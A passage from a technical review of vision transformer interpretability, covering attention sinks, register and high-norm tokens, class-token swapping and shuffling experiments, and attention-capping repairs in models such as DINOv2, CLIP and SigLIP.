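| DINO's class token | 4.89 | 70.9% |
| Linear scorer trained with the classifier | 4.80 | 71.6% |

Weighting the MAE's patch tokens by DINO's attention instead of the MAE's own raised the score by 3.1 points. The patch tokens themselves were unchanged, so the MAE's shortfall came largely from where it attended. Greater selectivity alone did not help. The MAE's most selective head concentrated its attention more than DINO did, but it gave worse results than the plain mean of the MAE's heads. Different heads attend to different parts of an image, and the most selective one may not attend to the object.

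Some newer masked-image models drop the class token. I-JEPA and CAPI predict the features of hidden patches rather than their pixels, and people usually average their patch tokens. Replacing that average with learned weights raised I-JEPA's accuracy from 77.7% to 79.2% and CAPI's from 76.2% to 82.4%. In MoCo-v3, which has a class token, learned weights on the patches only matched the class token's accuracy of 75.1%. DINO reached 76.6% with its class token and 75.2% with learned weights on its patches.

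### Attention sinks in five families of networks

Low entropy can also be misleading when most of the class token's attention lands on an attention sink, because the attention looks selective even though the sink may have nothing to do with the object. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* (2026), a post on the personal website of Adobe research scientist Lingzhi Zhang, compares sinks across several networks.

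Zhang adds up the attention that each token receives from all the others and itself:

$$c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}, \qquad r = \frac{\max_j c_j}{\text{median}_j\, c_j}$$

If every token spread its attention evenly, each $c_j$ would be 1 and so would the ratio $r$.

| Network | Class token? | Where the sinks form | Highest $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | yes | four patches in the top left corner, in every image | 292 |
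| Depth Anything V2, fine-tuned from DINOv2 | yes | the same four patches | 200 |
| CLIP | yes | class token in early and last layers, varying patches in between | 110 |
| SigLIP | no | four patches in the bottom left corner, in every image | 353 |
| DiT, an image generator | no | weak and temporary | 3.7 |

Suppose an image has 196 patches, four of them are equally strong sinks, and the rest all receive the same amount of attention. SigLIP's ratio of 353 would then mean that the four sinks receive about 88% of all attention. We can infer little from this ratio about how any single query divides its attention. For example, *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) ranks patches by attention to discard some of them, and the top weight there is about five times the median for CLIP but only about twice the median for SigLIP.

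A robotics project independently found SigLIP's fixed sinks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) used a SigLIP encoder to process images from a robot's three cameras. The tokens that produce the robot's movements attended strongly to the same few cells in all three cameras and in every frame. The 12 strongest cells received 31.9% of all attention to the images. The paper traces this to SigLIP's position embeddings, a few of which are very large. One has a length of 313, compared with an average of 22.

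They replaced each such cell's position embedding with the mean of its neighbours' and initialised new register tokens with the old embeddings. Attention then followed the objects and the robot's grippers. The experiment supports the role of the position embeddings but doesn't isolate it, because they made several changes together and continued training. Registers that started from neutral values had not taken over the sinks' role in early training.

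In a cleaner test on DINOv2, Zhang swapped the position embeddings of corner and central patches, which moved the sinks to the centre. Attention to the corners fell from 80.3 to 1.7, and attention to the centre rose from 1.0 to 79.8. Setting all position embeddings to zero removed the sinks.

In CLIP, attention to the class token depends on the learned vector $x_{\text{class}}$. Setting this vector to zero removed 99% of that attention, while zeroing the token's position embedding changed it by 0.5%. The mechanism is more like DINOv2's than it sounds, although Zhang treats the two as different. The class token enters the network as $x_{\text{class}} + E_{\text{pos}}^0$, a sum of two learned constants, and later computation is the same whichever one contains the signal. In all three networks, a learned constant marks one or a few positions in the sequence, and attention collects there. CLIP's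 middle-layer sinks are the exception, since they fall on different patches in different images.

Sinks are easy to confuse with high-norm patch tokens. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found that the two are nearly the same in DINOv2 Giant, but that in DINOv2 Large a patch can dominate the class token's attention map without having an unusually long vector. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) found that in Giant the class token's attention to a high-norm patch increases only after the patch's vector has grown. Despite this order, Zhang's interventions on a Base-size DINOv2 suggest that length itself attracts little attention. Swapping the directions of the keys between sinks and ordinary patches transferred 99% of the attention, while swapping only their lengths transferred less than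 2%. Layer normalisation removes most differences in length between patch vectors before the network computes the keys.

### Tokens that receive attention and contribute little

In CLIP's final layer, the class token attends to the middle-layer sink patches 56.5 times as much as to ordinary patches. When Zhang set two, four or eight of these sink patches to zero, zero-shot classification accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.7%, compared with 54.2% for the intact model, even though they would look like the most important parts of the picture on an attention map. This is the most direct evidence against reading CLIP's attention map as an explanation.

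These patches may even do slight harm. Lu and colleagues masked the sink tokens in the final layers of the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 and tested how well the model matched images with captions. All 12 retrieval scores on two datasets improved, by 0.1 to 2.3 points.

A token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little if its value vector is short. Softmax forces every token to distribute a total weight of one, even in a head that has nothing useful to add for that token. A sink with a value near zero gives the attention somewhere harmless to go. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that such a head has no other option once its attention is concentrated enough. Suppose a token gives the sink $s$ at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, no value is longer than $V$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens can cancel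 at most $\epsilon V$ of the sink's contribution, so

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.02V$, the sink's value can be at most 13% as long as the longest possible value.

Many sinks in DINOv2 Giant fit this description. Their value vectors are less than a fifth of the usual length, and most of these sinks are in the early and middle layers. In deeper layers, Fesser and colleagues found what they call broadcast sinks, which have values of normal length and add nearly the same vector to every token that attends to them. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero changed the final patch tokens considerably, while doing the same to a sink whose value was already near zero changed them very little.

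In the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested, most of what broadcast sinks distributed was the same for every image, rather than a summary of each one. When they replaced a sink's value with that of a sink from another image, the final patch tokens changed much less than when they inserted the value of an ordinary token. You can't tell from an attention map whether a patch informs the answer, is a sink that adds nothing, or is a sink that adds a constant.

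### Does the architecture decide where sinks form?

Zhang concludes from SigLIP that architecture, rather than the training objective, determines the kind of attention sink. CLIP and SigLIP both learn to match images with captions, but only CLIP has a class token to absorb surplus attention, so in SigLIP the surplus goes to patches.

SigLIP's encoder contains only patch tokens, so any sink it forms must be a patch. But the architecture doesn't require it to form a strong sink, or to keep the sink in the same place for every image. DiT also has only patch tokens, and it barely forms sinks. Zhang attributes this to DiT's gates, which scale down the output of every layer. If Zhang is right, the cause is still architectural, but it has nothing to do with the class token.

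DINOv2 is harder to reconcile with the argument because it has a class token, but its sinks are fixed patches like SigLIP's. Fesser and colleagues found that patches replace the class token as the main sink in the deeper layers of DINOv2 Large and Giant, and in those of two CLIP-style models and EVA, another large vision transformer. A class token evidently doesn't prevent patches from becoming sinks. In Zhang's comparison, CLIP and DINOv2 have the same readout and Base-size backbones, yet their sinks differ. Their training objectives and data are the more obvious explanation.

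The fixed location doesn't hold across all DINOv2 models. In the attention maps of a 24-block DINOv2 in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), the outliers appear around layer 18 and lie in uniform regions of the image, wherever those are. Zhang's corner sinks come from a smaller DINOv2 model.

Comparing CLIP with SigLIP doesn't isolate the readout either, because the two also differ in their loss function and training data. The SigLIP that Schaffer and colleagues trained with a class token, on OpenCLIP's architecture, would make a better comparison. If its sinks moved to the class token, that would be good evidence for Zhang's explanation. Depth Anything V2 doesn't help much, because it started from DINOv2's weights. It kept DINOv2's sinks after training on a new task, but fine-tuning may simply leave existing sinks in place.

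The evidence that architecture matters is stronger for other components. In DINOv2 Giant, adding registers moves most of the sink attention from the patches and the class token to the registers, although both near-zero-value sinks and broadcast sinks remain. Fesser and colleagues also trained two large ViTs on the same images with the same objective, one with a learned gate on the output of each attention layer. The gate lets a head reduce its output directly, without a near-zero-value sink. Those sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The exact numbers are uncertain because there was only one network of each kind. The result conflicts with Zhang's suggestion that the right gates would suppress sinks, as they seem to in DiT. Unlike DiT's gates, which scale all tokens equally, these gates act on each token separately.

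## Swapping tokens between images to find where the decision forms

Activation patching can show that the answer depends on a token, which a decoded label or a high attention weight does not. Swapping a token's vector between two images at each layer in turn shows at which layers each kind of token starts or stops affecting the answer.

### Counting black shapes

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, swapped tokens between images to study counting, a task in which no single patch contains the answer. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 on synthetic images with one to ten black shapes, each a square that fills one patch or a rectangle that fills three. Every patch is either fully black or empty, so they knew which tokens covered which shape. By the end of training, the network counted the shapes correctly in every training and test image.

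In their main example, one image contains a square A and a rectangle B, and the network answers 2. The other image is the same without B, and the network answers 1. They made six kinds of swap at every layer and measured the difference between the logits for 2 and 1.

| Vectors copied | Copied into | Change in the answer | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's patches | one-shape image | 1 to 2 | early layers |
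| Empty patches at B's position | two-shape image | 2 to 1 | early layers |
| A's patch | one-shape image | 1 to 2 | middle layers |
| A's patch | two-shape image | 2 to 1 | middle layers |
| Class token | one-shape image | 1 to 2 | final layers |
| Class token | two-shape image | 2 to 1 | final layers |

Copying B's tokens in an early layer works much like drawing B into the picture, because most of the attention layers come later. More surprisingly, when A's token was copied, the answer matched the image the token came from, even though A sits at the same position in both images. A token that recorded only "black square here" would have left the count unchanged, so by the middle layers A's token contained information about the rest of the image, which only attention could have brought there.

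It is less clear why B's tokens stop working after the early layers. They come from the same two-shape run as A's token, so they should contain similar information about the total. Huang and Chang don't explain the difference.

The count in a middle-layer token is also incomplete, as images with more shapes show:

| Image that receives the copy | Tokens copied | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle only | Rectangle, from a three-shape image | 2 (blocks 8–9) |
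| Rectangle only | Rectangle and one square, from a three-shape image | 2 |
| Two squares | Both squares, from a three-shape image | 3 (blocks 7–10) |
| Rectangle only | Rectangle, from a four-shape image | 2 (blocks 7–9) |
| Rectangle only | Rectangle and one square, from a four-shape image | 3 (blocks 7–8), then 2 (block 9) |
| Rectangle only | Rectangle and two squares, from a four-shape image | never 4 |

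When the rectangle and one square came from a four-shape image, the answer for swaps in blocks 7 and 8 was 3, between the two shapes present after the swap and the four in the source image. The background tokens may also hold part of the count, so those left in place pull the answer back towards the old total. This is a guess, because Huang and Chang didn't swap background tokens on their own in these images. They found the same general pattern across the 20 image pairs they tested, but all in one trained network.

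### Readable too early and too late

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens. In the middle layers, the accuracy of the class token probe rose sharply to over 90%, yet swapping the class token there did not change the answer. Swapping object tokens in the middle layers did change the answer, although probes read the count from them poorly there. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens had no effect.

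The architecture explains part of this mismatch, since patch tokens can't affect a class-token classifier after the last block. But in the four-shape example, copying the rectangle had already stopped working by block 10. The class token could still attend to the patches in two more attention layers, so training made the patches' count irrelevant that early.

The finding that middle-layer object tokens affect the answer although a probe can hardly read them is weaker than it looks. The probe had to pick one of ten counts from a single token, while a successful swap only had to change the network's answer from one count to another. A token could contain a rough signal for "more shapes than this" and still fail the probe's test. The probe also learned from only about 750 vectors of length 768, because three quarters of the 1,000 images were used for training and each image supplied one token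 of each kind. A linear classifier can fit that many examples without finding a rule that works on new ones. The class token's probe succeeded with the same amount of data, so its result doesn't have this problem.

Huang and Chang offer a tentative account of how the count moves. In the early layers, the answer depends on what each object token records about its own patch. In the middle layers, attention keeps moving partial totals from the object tokens to the class token, so a value swapped into the class token can still change. By the final layers, attention no longer adds anything to the class token that alters the answer.

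### Shuffled class tokens in five pretrained models

*Lab Note*, a blog post published in January 2026 by a researcher writing as lrast, found the same late handover with ordinary photographs, a more usual task for a vision transformer than counting squares. It tests five pretrained models on ImageNet: a ViT-B/16, a DeiT, a BEiT, the Base-size DINOv2 and CLIP ViT-B/32. At a chosen layer, lrast shuffled the class tokens among the 128 images of a random batch, left all the patch tokens in place, and measured the accuracy of the final predictions. Each image had only a 1 in 128 chance of getting its own class token back, so nearly every image continued with one from a different picture.

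Linear probes trained separately on each layer's class token became steadily more accurate with depth. But shuffling class tokens between images hardly affected the final accuracy until the last layers, even at depths where a good deal about the label could be decoded from the token.

Some of the models also use other tokens to make their predictions, which could hide the damage from shuffling class tokens. This DeiT has a distillation token, an extra learned token trained to imitate a convolutional network's predictions, and its output averages the two tokens' predictions. The DINOv2 classifier takes the mean of the patch tokens alongside the class token. When lrast switched off these other inputs, shuffling in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance. This confirms that the shuffle worked as intended, but the drop in that layer isn't evidence about the effect of training, because the classifier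 was receiving only another image's class token.

When a model reads its prediction from the class token, the architecture guarantees that the prediction follows the patches if tokens are shuffled between images before block 1, and the class token if they are shuffled after the last block. Training determines only the depth at which the switch happens, which in these networks is in the last few blocks.

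This agrees with the training comparison in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, where a network that added the class token only at block 11 or 12 did no worse than the standard design. The note covers only Base-size models, and the handover may come earlier in larger networks, since the class token of the giant DINOv2 is almost in its final state one block before the end.

### CLIP and the choice of classifier

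CLIP seems to be the most extreme of the five models, since shuffling its class tokens had little effect at any layer, including the last. *Lab Note* concludes that the information in them is never used. That is true of the classifier in the experiment, which averaged CLIP's final patch tokens and applied a trained linear layer to the mean. But CLIP as OpenAI trained it does use the final class token, which it compares with the caption.

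Two of the note's observations suggest the same conclusion. Accuracy with the averaged patches was quite poor, and a linear probe on the final class token did better, as Lu and colleagues also found in a larger CLIP model.

The same frozen CLIP encoder therefore gives opposite results depending on which classifier we attach. If we shuffle the class tokens between images after block 12, a classifier on the patch mean makes exactly the same predictions as before, while one on the class token gets nearly every image wrong. The encoder's weights and hidden vectors are the same in both cases. We can't locate the decision in the encoder alone, because a token can only be part of the decision if the readout depends on it.

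CLIP's patches can attend to the class token in every block, so the shuffle also exposed them to a token from the wrong image, yet accuracy from the averaged patches barely fell. This is hard to reconcile with *FlowCut* (2025), which argues from attention patterns that patches in the early layers attend mostly to their neighbours and the class token, and so must get information about distant regions through the class token. If CLIP's patches relied on the class token in this way to represent the image's class, the shuffle should have given them misleading information and lowered accuracy. They may still rely on it for details that an ImageNet classifier doesn't need.

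### Unused, overwritten or redundant

The title of the note says that early information in class tokens is "not used", but the experiment supports a narrower claim. If we swap the class token of image A for that of image B after block $\ell$, the final class token is

$$\tilde z_L^0 = z_\ell^0(B) + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (\tilde a_k + \tilde m_k)$$

where $\tilde a_k$ and $\tilde m_k$ are what the attention layer and MLP of block $k$ add after the swap. The residual connection carries B's vector all the way to the end. For the prediction to follow A, the later terms must outweigh B's contribution or cancel it, unless it lies in directions that the classifier ignores.

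If the later blocks outweighed the class token's early content, a plot of accuracy would look as if the network didn't use that content. Suppose that by block 6 the class token of a cat picture has contributed 1 to the "cat" logit, and the later blocks add 9. The intact network gives "cat" 10 and "truck" 0. If we replace that token after block 6 with one from a truck picture, which has contributed 1 to the "truck" logit, and the later blocks still add 9 to "cat", the logits become 9 and 1. The gap falls from 10 to 8, but the prediction is still "cat", so shuffling would not change accuracy in this example. Huang and Chang's logit differences are more sensitive because they can show such a shift before the prediction changes.

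Later layers could also overwrite the early content, either by adding a vector that cancels it or by adding so much that normalisation shrinks it to almost nothing. There is some evidence that the content at least changes form. When lrast applied ViT-B/16's final classifier to the class token at layer 5, accuracy was only about 10%, although the correct class was usually among the top 5% of classes. Probes trained for each layer did much better. The early class token therefore does not hold the label in the form the final classifier requires. Later blocks would have to convert it or recompute the label from the patches, and the shuffling results suggest that they can recompute it.

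The two sources may also be redundant, with the patches containing everything the early class token contains, so that the network normally uses both copies but can do without either. Shuffling class tokens cannot rule this out, because it leaves the patches' copy intact. It shows only that the patches are enough to determine the answer, even when the class token contains conflicting information. One could test whether the class token's copy ever matters by swapping the class token while also removing the class information from the patches, or by blurring the patches partway through the network and checking whether an intact class token helps.

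The class token may also perform computations that don't depend on the particular image, such as forming a query that matches objects in general. Shuffling class tokens between photographs would not disrupt these computations, because any photograph's class token could perform them.

### Registers with interchangeable contents

Register tokens are an example of this last kind. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) compared setting the registers to zero with shuffling them between images. They applied each intervention after every block of DINOv2 with registers and its successor DINOv3, then trained linear classifiers on the final class token.

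| Small model | Intact | Registers set to zero | Registers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | 67.3% | 48.4% | 67.8% |
| DINOv3 | 62.0% | 25.4% | 62.0% |

Probes can decode an image's class from individual registers, yet swapping registers between images did not reduce classification performance and lowered patch matching and segmentation scores by at most 0.6 points. Replacing each register with its average over many images worked about as well. Zeroing the registers caused large losses because it gave the network vectors unlike those it received in training. Zeroing also changed the patches' vectors much more than swapping did. In DINOv2, their average cosine similarity to their original values was 0.605 after zeroing and 0.952 after swapping.

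These networks need registers with ordinary values, but for the tasks tested, the registers don't have to come from the image being processed. This is a reason to trust swaps more than deletions in general. In DINOv2 without registers, for example, zeroing the class token lowered a patch-based segmentation score from 70.8 to 33.7 mIoU. Zeroing the class token may be as disruptive as zeroing a register, so the drop isn't necessarily strong evidence that patches depend on the class token.

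For contrast, Parodi and colleagues replaced the class token with its average, including at the output of the last block, which is the classifier's input. Accuracy was 0.1%, which was unavoidable because the classifier received the same vector for every image and had to predict the same class each time. The result therefore doesn't support their reading that the token's content is specific to each image. Replacing the class token only in the early blocks would be informative.

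Even if the label doesn't depend on the early class token, other tokens may still use information from it. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* found that in the giant DINOv2, patches that later become high-norm tokens start to attend unusually strongly to the class token around layer 12. This attention peaks at layers 16 and 17, when the patches' vectors begin to grow. Swapping class tokens while recording the patches' norms would test whether information from the class token causes this growth.

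### What other readouts predict

Nobody appears to have published the same layer-by-layer swaps for a classifier trained with average pooling, or for SigLIP with its own attention-pooling head. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) patches the pooled and projected vectors in contrastive encoders, but the readout has already combined the tokens by then, so the swap can't show which tokens mattered.

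The closest experiments concern systems in which a language model reads the image's final patch tokens. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested five such systems from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families on questions about which object lies next to which. They trained linear probes on the tokens of three objects in a row to predict each object's place in the order. When they applied the same probes to background tokens, the predictions formed strips lined up with the objects, so the background tokens also encoded the layout. Amplifying this signal across all the image tokens corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers on COCO photographs.

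Changing the final patch tokens therefore changes the answer here, though it could not affect a class-token classifier. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) swapped the encoder's whole final output, which restored 98% to 100% of the original answer. The architecture mostly explains this result, since the language model gets its information about the picture from that output. Swapping single attention heads inside the encoder restored very little, which suggests that no single head supplies the spatial relation.

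Models that use average pooling or attention pooling have no class token, so their predictions depend only on the patch tokens. Swapping all the patch tokens between two images therefore always swaps the predictions, whatever the depth. To find where the decision forms, we can instead swap only some of the patches, such as those that cover the object.

Suppose an average-pooled network has spread its evidence, so all 196 final patch tokens have a "cat" logit of 10 and a "truck" logit of 0. If we replace the ten patches that show the cat with ten from a truck picture, each with a "truck" logit of 10 and a "cat" logit of 0, the image's average logits are still 9.49 for "cat" and only 0.51 for "truck". The same swap could change the answer to "truck" if we made it before the evidence spread. In such a network, object patches would lose influence to the other patches with depth, whereas in the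 counting network they lose it to a class token. If the network never spreads its evidence, the object patches should keep most of their influence to the end.

With attention pooling, a few patches can still decide the answer after the last block. Suppose a linear pooling head gives those ten cat patches 80% of its weight, and the background patches have logits of 0 for both classes. Replacing the ten with truck patches that have the same attention scores changes "cat" from 8 to 0 and "truck" from 0 to 8. SigLIP's head also has an MLP, so its logits would not change by exactly these amounts, but swapping heavily weighted object patches should still work right up to the readout. If it stopped working earlier, that would mean SigLIP had already copied the answer to other patches and the head was reading it from them.

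## Restricting what patches read from the class token and from one another

Researchers can change which patch and class tokens can read from one another without swapping the tokens' contents. They do this either by editing a trained network's attention weights or by training a new network with some connections blocked. This is the most direct way to test what bidirectional attention does. Much of this work began as an attempt to explain a fault in the patch tokens of large models.

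### Long vectors on plain background

DINOv2 did poorly with LOST, an object-finding method that had worked well with the original DINO. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to a few patch tokens with very long vectors. In the Giant model, most patch tokens had a norm, or length, below 100, but 2.37% were above 150, a hand-picked cut-off. These high-norm tokens separated from the rest around block 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had them. They occurred at patches that resembled their neighbours, often in plain background.

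Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

High-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch and gained information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. If so, spare tokens should be able to serve the same purpose. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with four spare tokens each, called registers, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three. With registers, LOST's success rate on PASCAL VOC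 2007 rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP.

Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed these findings for DINOv2 Giant and found high-norm tokens in smaller models too. In a Base-size OpenCLIP model, a probe on one high-norm token reached 69.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.2% for a probe on an ordinary patch.

### Memory, or a constant?

The probes show that high-norm tokens contain information about the whole image, but not that the network retrieves it. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues looked for the source of the high-norm vectors in a Base-size OpenCLIP, where they appear after the MLP of layer 6. A few MLP units were strongly active on exactly the affected patches. For ten such units, they copied each unit's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the unit to zero everywhere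 else. The high-norm vector moved to that patch. They could also move it to an added blank token outside the image, which they call a test-time register.

Setting the units to zero without moving their activations anywhere lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%, so this network needs its long vectors. Jiang and colleagues then gave every attention head one extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, which they got by averaging a test-time register's keys and values over 1,000 images:

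$$o_i = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{D_h}}\, v' + \sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h}}\, v_j}{e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{D_h}} + \sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h}}}$$

Accuracy returned to 71.3%. Since $k'$ and $v'$ are the same for every image, they can't store information about a particular image. At least for this task, the network needs a fixed target for surplus attention and a fixed vector in return, rather than a memory. Parodi and colleagues' finding that registers from other images work just as well supports this. High-norm tokens may still contain global information, but the network can classify without retrieving it from them.

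In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) argue that these tokens carry texture and background instead of global information. They applied sparse autoencoders, which describe each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, to layer 8 of DINOv2 Small. Removing the five most active features from the high-norm tokens lowered the representation's cosine similarity to the original by only 0.31%, while removing them from registers lowered it by 48.17%. However, both Darcet and Baxevanakis found that DINOv2 Small has no distinct group of high-norm tokens, so Varma and colleagues used the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the Giant model. The register result is also hard to interpret, because removing the five least active features lowered similarity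 by nearly as much, 47.05%.

### Capping what patches read from the class token

In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) argue that background patches get information about the whole image from the class token, which every patch can read in every block.

They followed 100 photographs through the 24 blocks of DINOv2 Large and sorted the patches into three groups. Foreground patches contain at least one pixel of an object. A background patch is "rogue" if the class token attends to it in the final block more than to any foreground patch. All other background patches are ordinary. This definition uses attention instead of norm, and Baxevanakis and colleagues found that the two can pick out different patches in this model. Here they mostly coincide, since the rogue patches had an average norm of 523, against 54 for ordinary background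 patches.

Rogue patches first read the class token unusually heavily in blocks 13 to 15, peaking at 40% of their attention in block 15. Their norms rose sharply around block 17, where Jiang and colleagues also found the jump. The class token began to concentrate its attention on these patches only in blocks 18 to 20.

This order fits the proposal but doesn't prove it, so Ma and colleagues intervened. They capped the attention $A_{iC}$ that any patch $i$ can give to the class token at a maximum $\Omega$ in every block, and shared out the excess among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights:

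$$\tilde A_{iC} = \min(A_{iC}, \Omega), \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{1-\min(A_{iC},\Omega)}{1-A_{iC}}$$

For example, if a patch gives the class token 0.4 of its attention and the cap is 0.1, the other weights grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The class token can still read every patch as before.

| Cap $\Omega$ | Norm of rogue patches | Norm of ordinary background | Class token's attention to rogue patches | Class token's attention to foreground |
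|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 523 | 54 | 0.286 | 0.415 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 | 0.410 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.216 | 0.419 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 | 0.450 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 | 0.450 |

As the patches could read less from the class token, the rogue vectors became shorter and the class token later attended to them less. The average norm of ordinary background patches also fell slightly, so the long vectors evidently did not move to other patches on a large scale.

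The effect differs greatly between models. In DINOv2 Giant, full blocking reduced the rogue patches' norm from 478 to 53, about the same as ordinary background. In OpenCLIP Large, it reduced the norm only from 109 to 89, while ordinary background stayed near 24. Blocking removed 99% of the rogue patches' excess norm over ordinary background in DINOv2 Giant, 84% in DINOv2 Large and 22% in OpenCLIP Large. Reading the class token is therefore a major cause of the long vectors in the DINOv2 models and a minor one in OpenCLIP.

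The dose-response tables have no control in which the patches lose the same amount of attention to some other token. The MLPs that lengthen a vector respond to particular patterns in it, so any large disturbance in earlier blocks might stop them from lengthening it. The steady decline with tighter caps makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Why repeated reading makes tokens alike

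Ma and colleagues also prove that repeated reading pulls patches towards the class token, in a much simplified transformer. It has no MLPs, no normalisation and no learned projections, so each token just adds a weighted average of the existing vectors to its own. They also assume that the class token keeps its direction and doubles in length at every block:

$$h_i' = h_i + a_{iC}\,h_C + \sum_j a_{ij}\,h_j, \qquad h_C' = 2h_C$$

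Let $e_i = h_i - h_C$ be the difference between patch $i$ and the class token. Because the attention weights sum to one, the update gives

$$e_i' = e_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,e_j$$

Suppose every patch gives the class token at least $\varepsilon$ of its attention, and let $E$ be the length of the largest difference. The weights $a_{ij}$ then sum to at most $1-\varepsilon$, so no new difference is longer than $(2-\varepsilon)E$. The class token has meanwhile doubled. Relative to the class token's length, the largest difference therefore shrinks at each block by a factor of at least

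$$\frac{2-\varepsilon}{2} = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the factor is 0.8, so four blocks are enough to more than halve it.

Because of its assumptions, the proposition illustrates the mechanism but does not model DINOv2. It assumes that every patch reads the class token and concludes that every patch becomes similar to the class token, whereas real networks have only a few rogue patches. In the limit, the patches have the same norm as the class token, so the proposition does not explain why patch norms would rise sharply. Ma and colleagues acknowledge both gaps.

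The proof also doesn't depend on $C$ being a class token, so it works for any token that attends only to itself and that all the others read, including a patch that has become an attention sink.

### Repairing trained models

Ma and colleagues tried three repairs. Masking sets the cap to zero at inference and changes no weights. Surgery adds a correction to the value vectors in a few blocks. Using 500 images, it finds up to three columns of each head's value matrix that repeatedly contribute most to the class token's value. With these columns, scaled to length 1, as the matrix $D$, it subtracts their positive components from every patch's value $z_i$:

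$$\tilde z_i = z_i - \alpha D\,[D^\top z_i]_+$$

Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network and penalizes it when a few patches attend to the class token far more than the rest do. Surgery and fine-tuning also keep the mask.

The table gives the percentage of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which an unsupervised method found the object, and OpenCLIP's mIoU for zero-shot segmentation on VOC 2012.

| | Object found, DINOv2 Large | Object found, DINOv2 Giant | Segmentation, OpenCLIP Large |
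|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.1 | 52.4 | 33.4 |
| Trained registers | 65.6 | 64.8 | not available |
| Test-time register | 64.6 | 62.2 | 35.1 |
| Masking | 61.7 | 62.1 | 40.5 |
| Surgery | 66.3 | 65.3 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.7 | not tested | 45.1 |

Surprisingly, masking improved OpenCLIP's segmentation by seven points while hardly shortening its abnormally long patch vectors. A test-time register, which is designed to remove those vectors from the patches, added less than two points. High norms therefore can't be the main problem with OpenCLIP's patch tokens, and what ordinary patches read from the class token probably matters more.

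The surgery removes the same columns for every image, which suggests that part of the harmful content patches read from the class token is a constant and not a summary of that image.

Ma and colleagues expect bigger gains from restricting this reading throughout training, but they did not train a network from scratch. In the closest existing experiment, Marouani and colleagues trained a large DINOv2-style model whose patches could not read the class token because it was added late, and segmentation got worse. That design also stopped the class token from reading the patches in the early blocks, which Ma and colleagues would still allow, so it does not test their proposal in isolation.

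### Background patches that resemble the class token

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) argues that high norms are only a symptom. It measures the cosine similarity between each final patch token and the class token, or the pooled vector in networks without a class token. Its Point-in-Box score is the percentage of images in which the most similar patch lies inside the box around the object.

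| Network | High-norm tokens? | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, trained with labels | no | 68.4 |
| ViT, trained with labels | yes | 42.7 |
| The same with registers | no | 41.5 |
| DINO ViT | no | 45.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT | yes | 39.8 |
| The same with registers | no | 37.6 |

Registers remove the long vectors but don't bring the most similar patch back to the object. The original DINO never had long vectors, yet it scores about as low as the others. So the long vectors and the misplaced patch are separate phenomena, even if they sometimes share a cause.

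Shi and colleagues then deleted patches from the input of a ViT-B/16. Removing the half most similar to the class token did not hurt accuracy, and at some levels of deletion accuracy rose by 1.2%. Removing the least similar patches lowered accuracy by up to 60%. They conclude that the network is lazy, in that information about the object spreads into the plentiful background patches during training and the class token uses these patches as a shortcut.

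The deletions show that the network doesn't need the background's pixels, but not whether it uses background tokens after information about the object has reached them. Testing that would require deleting the tokens in a late block.

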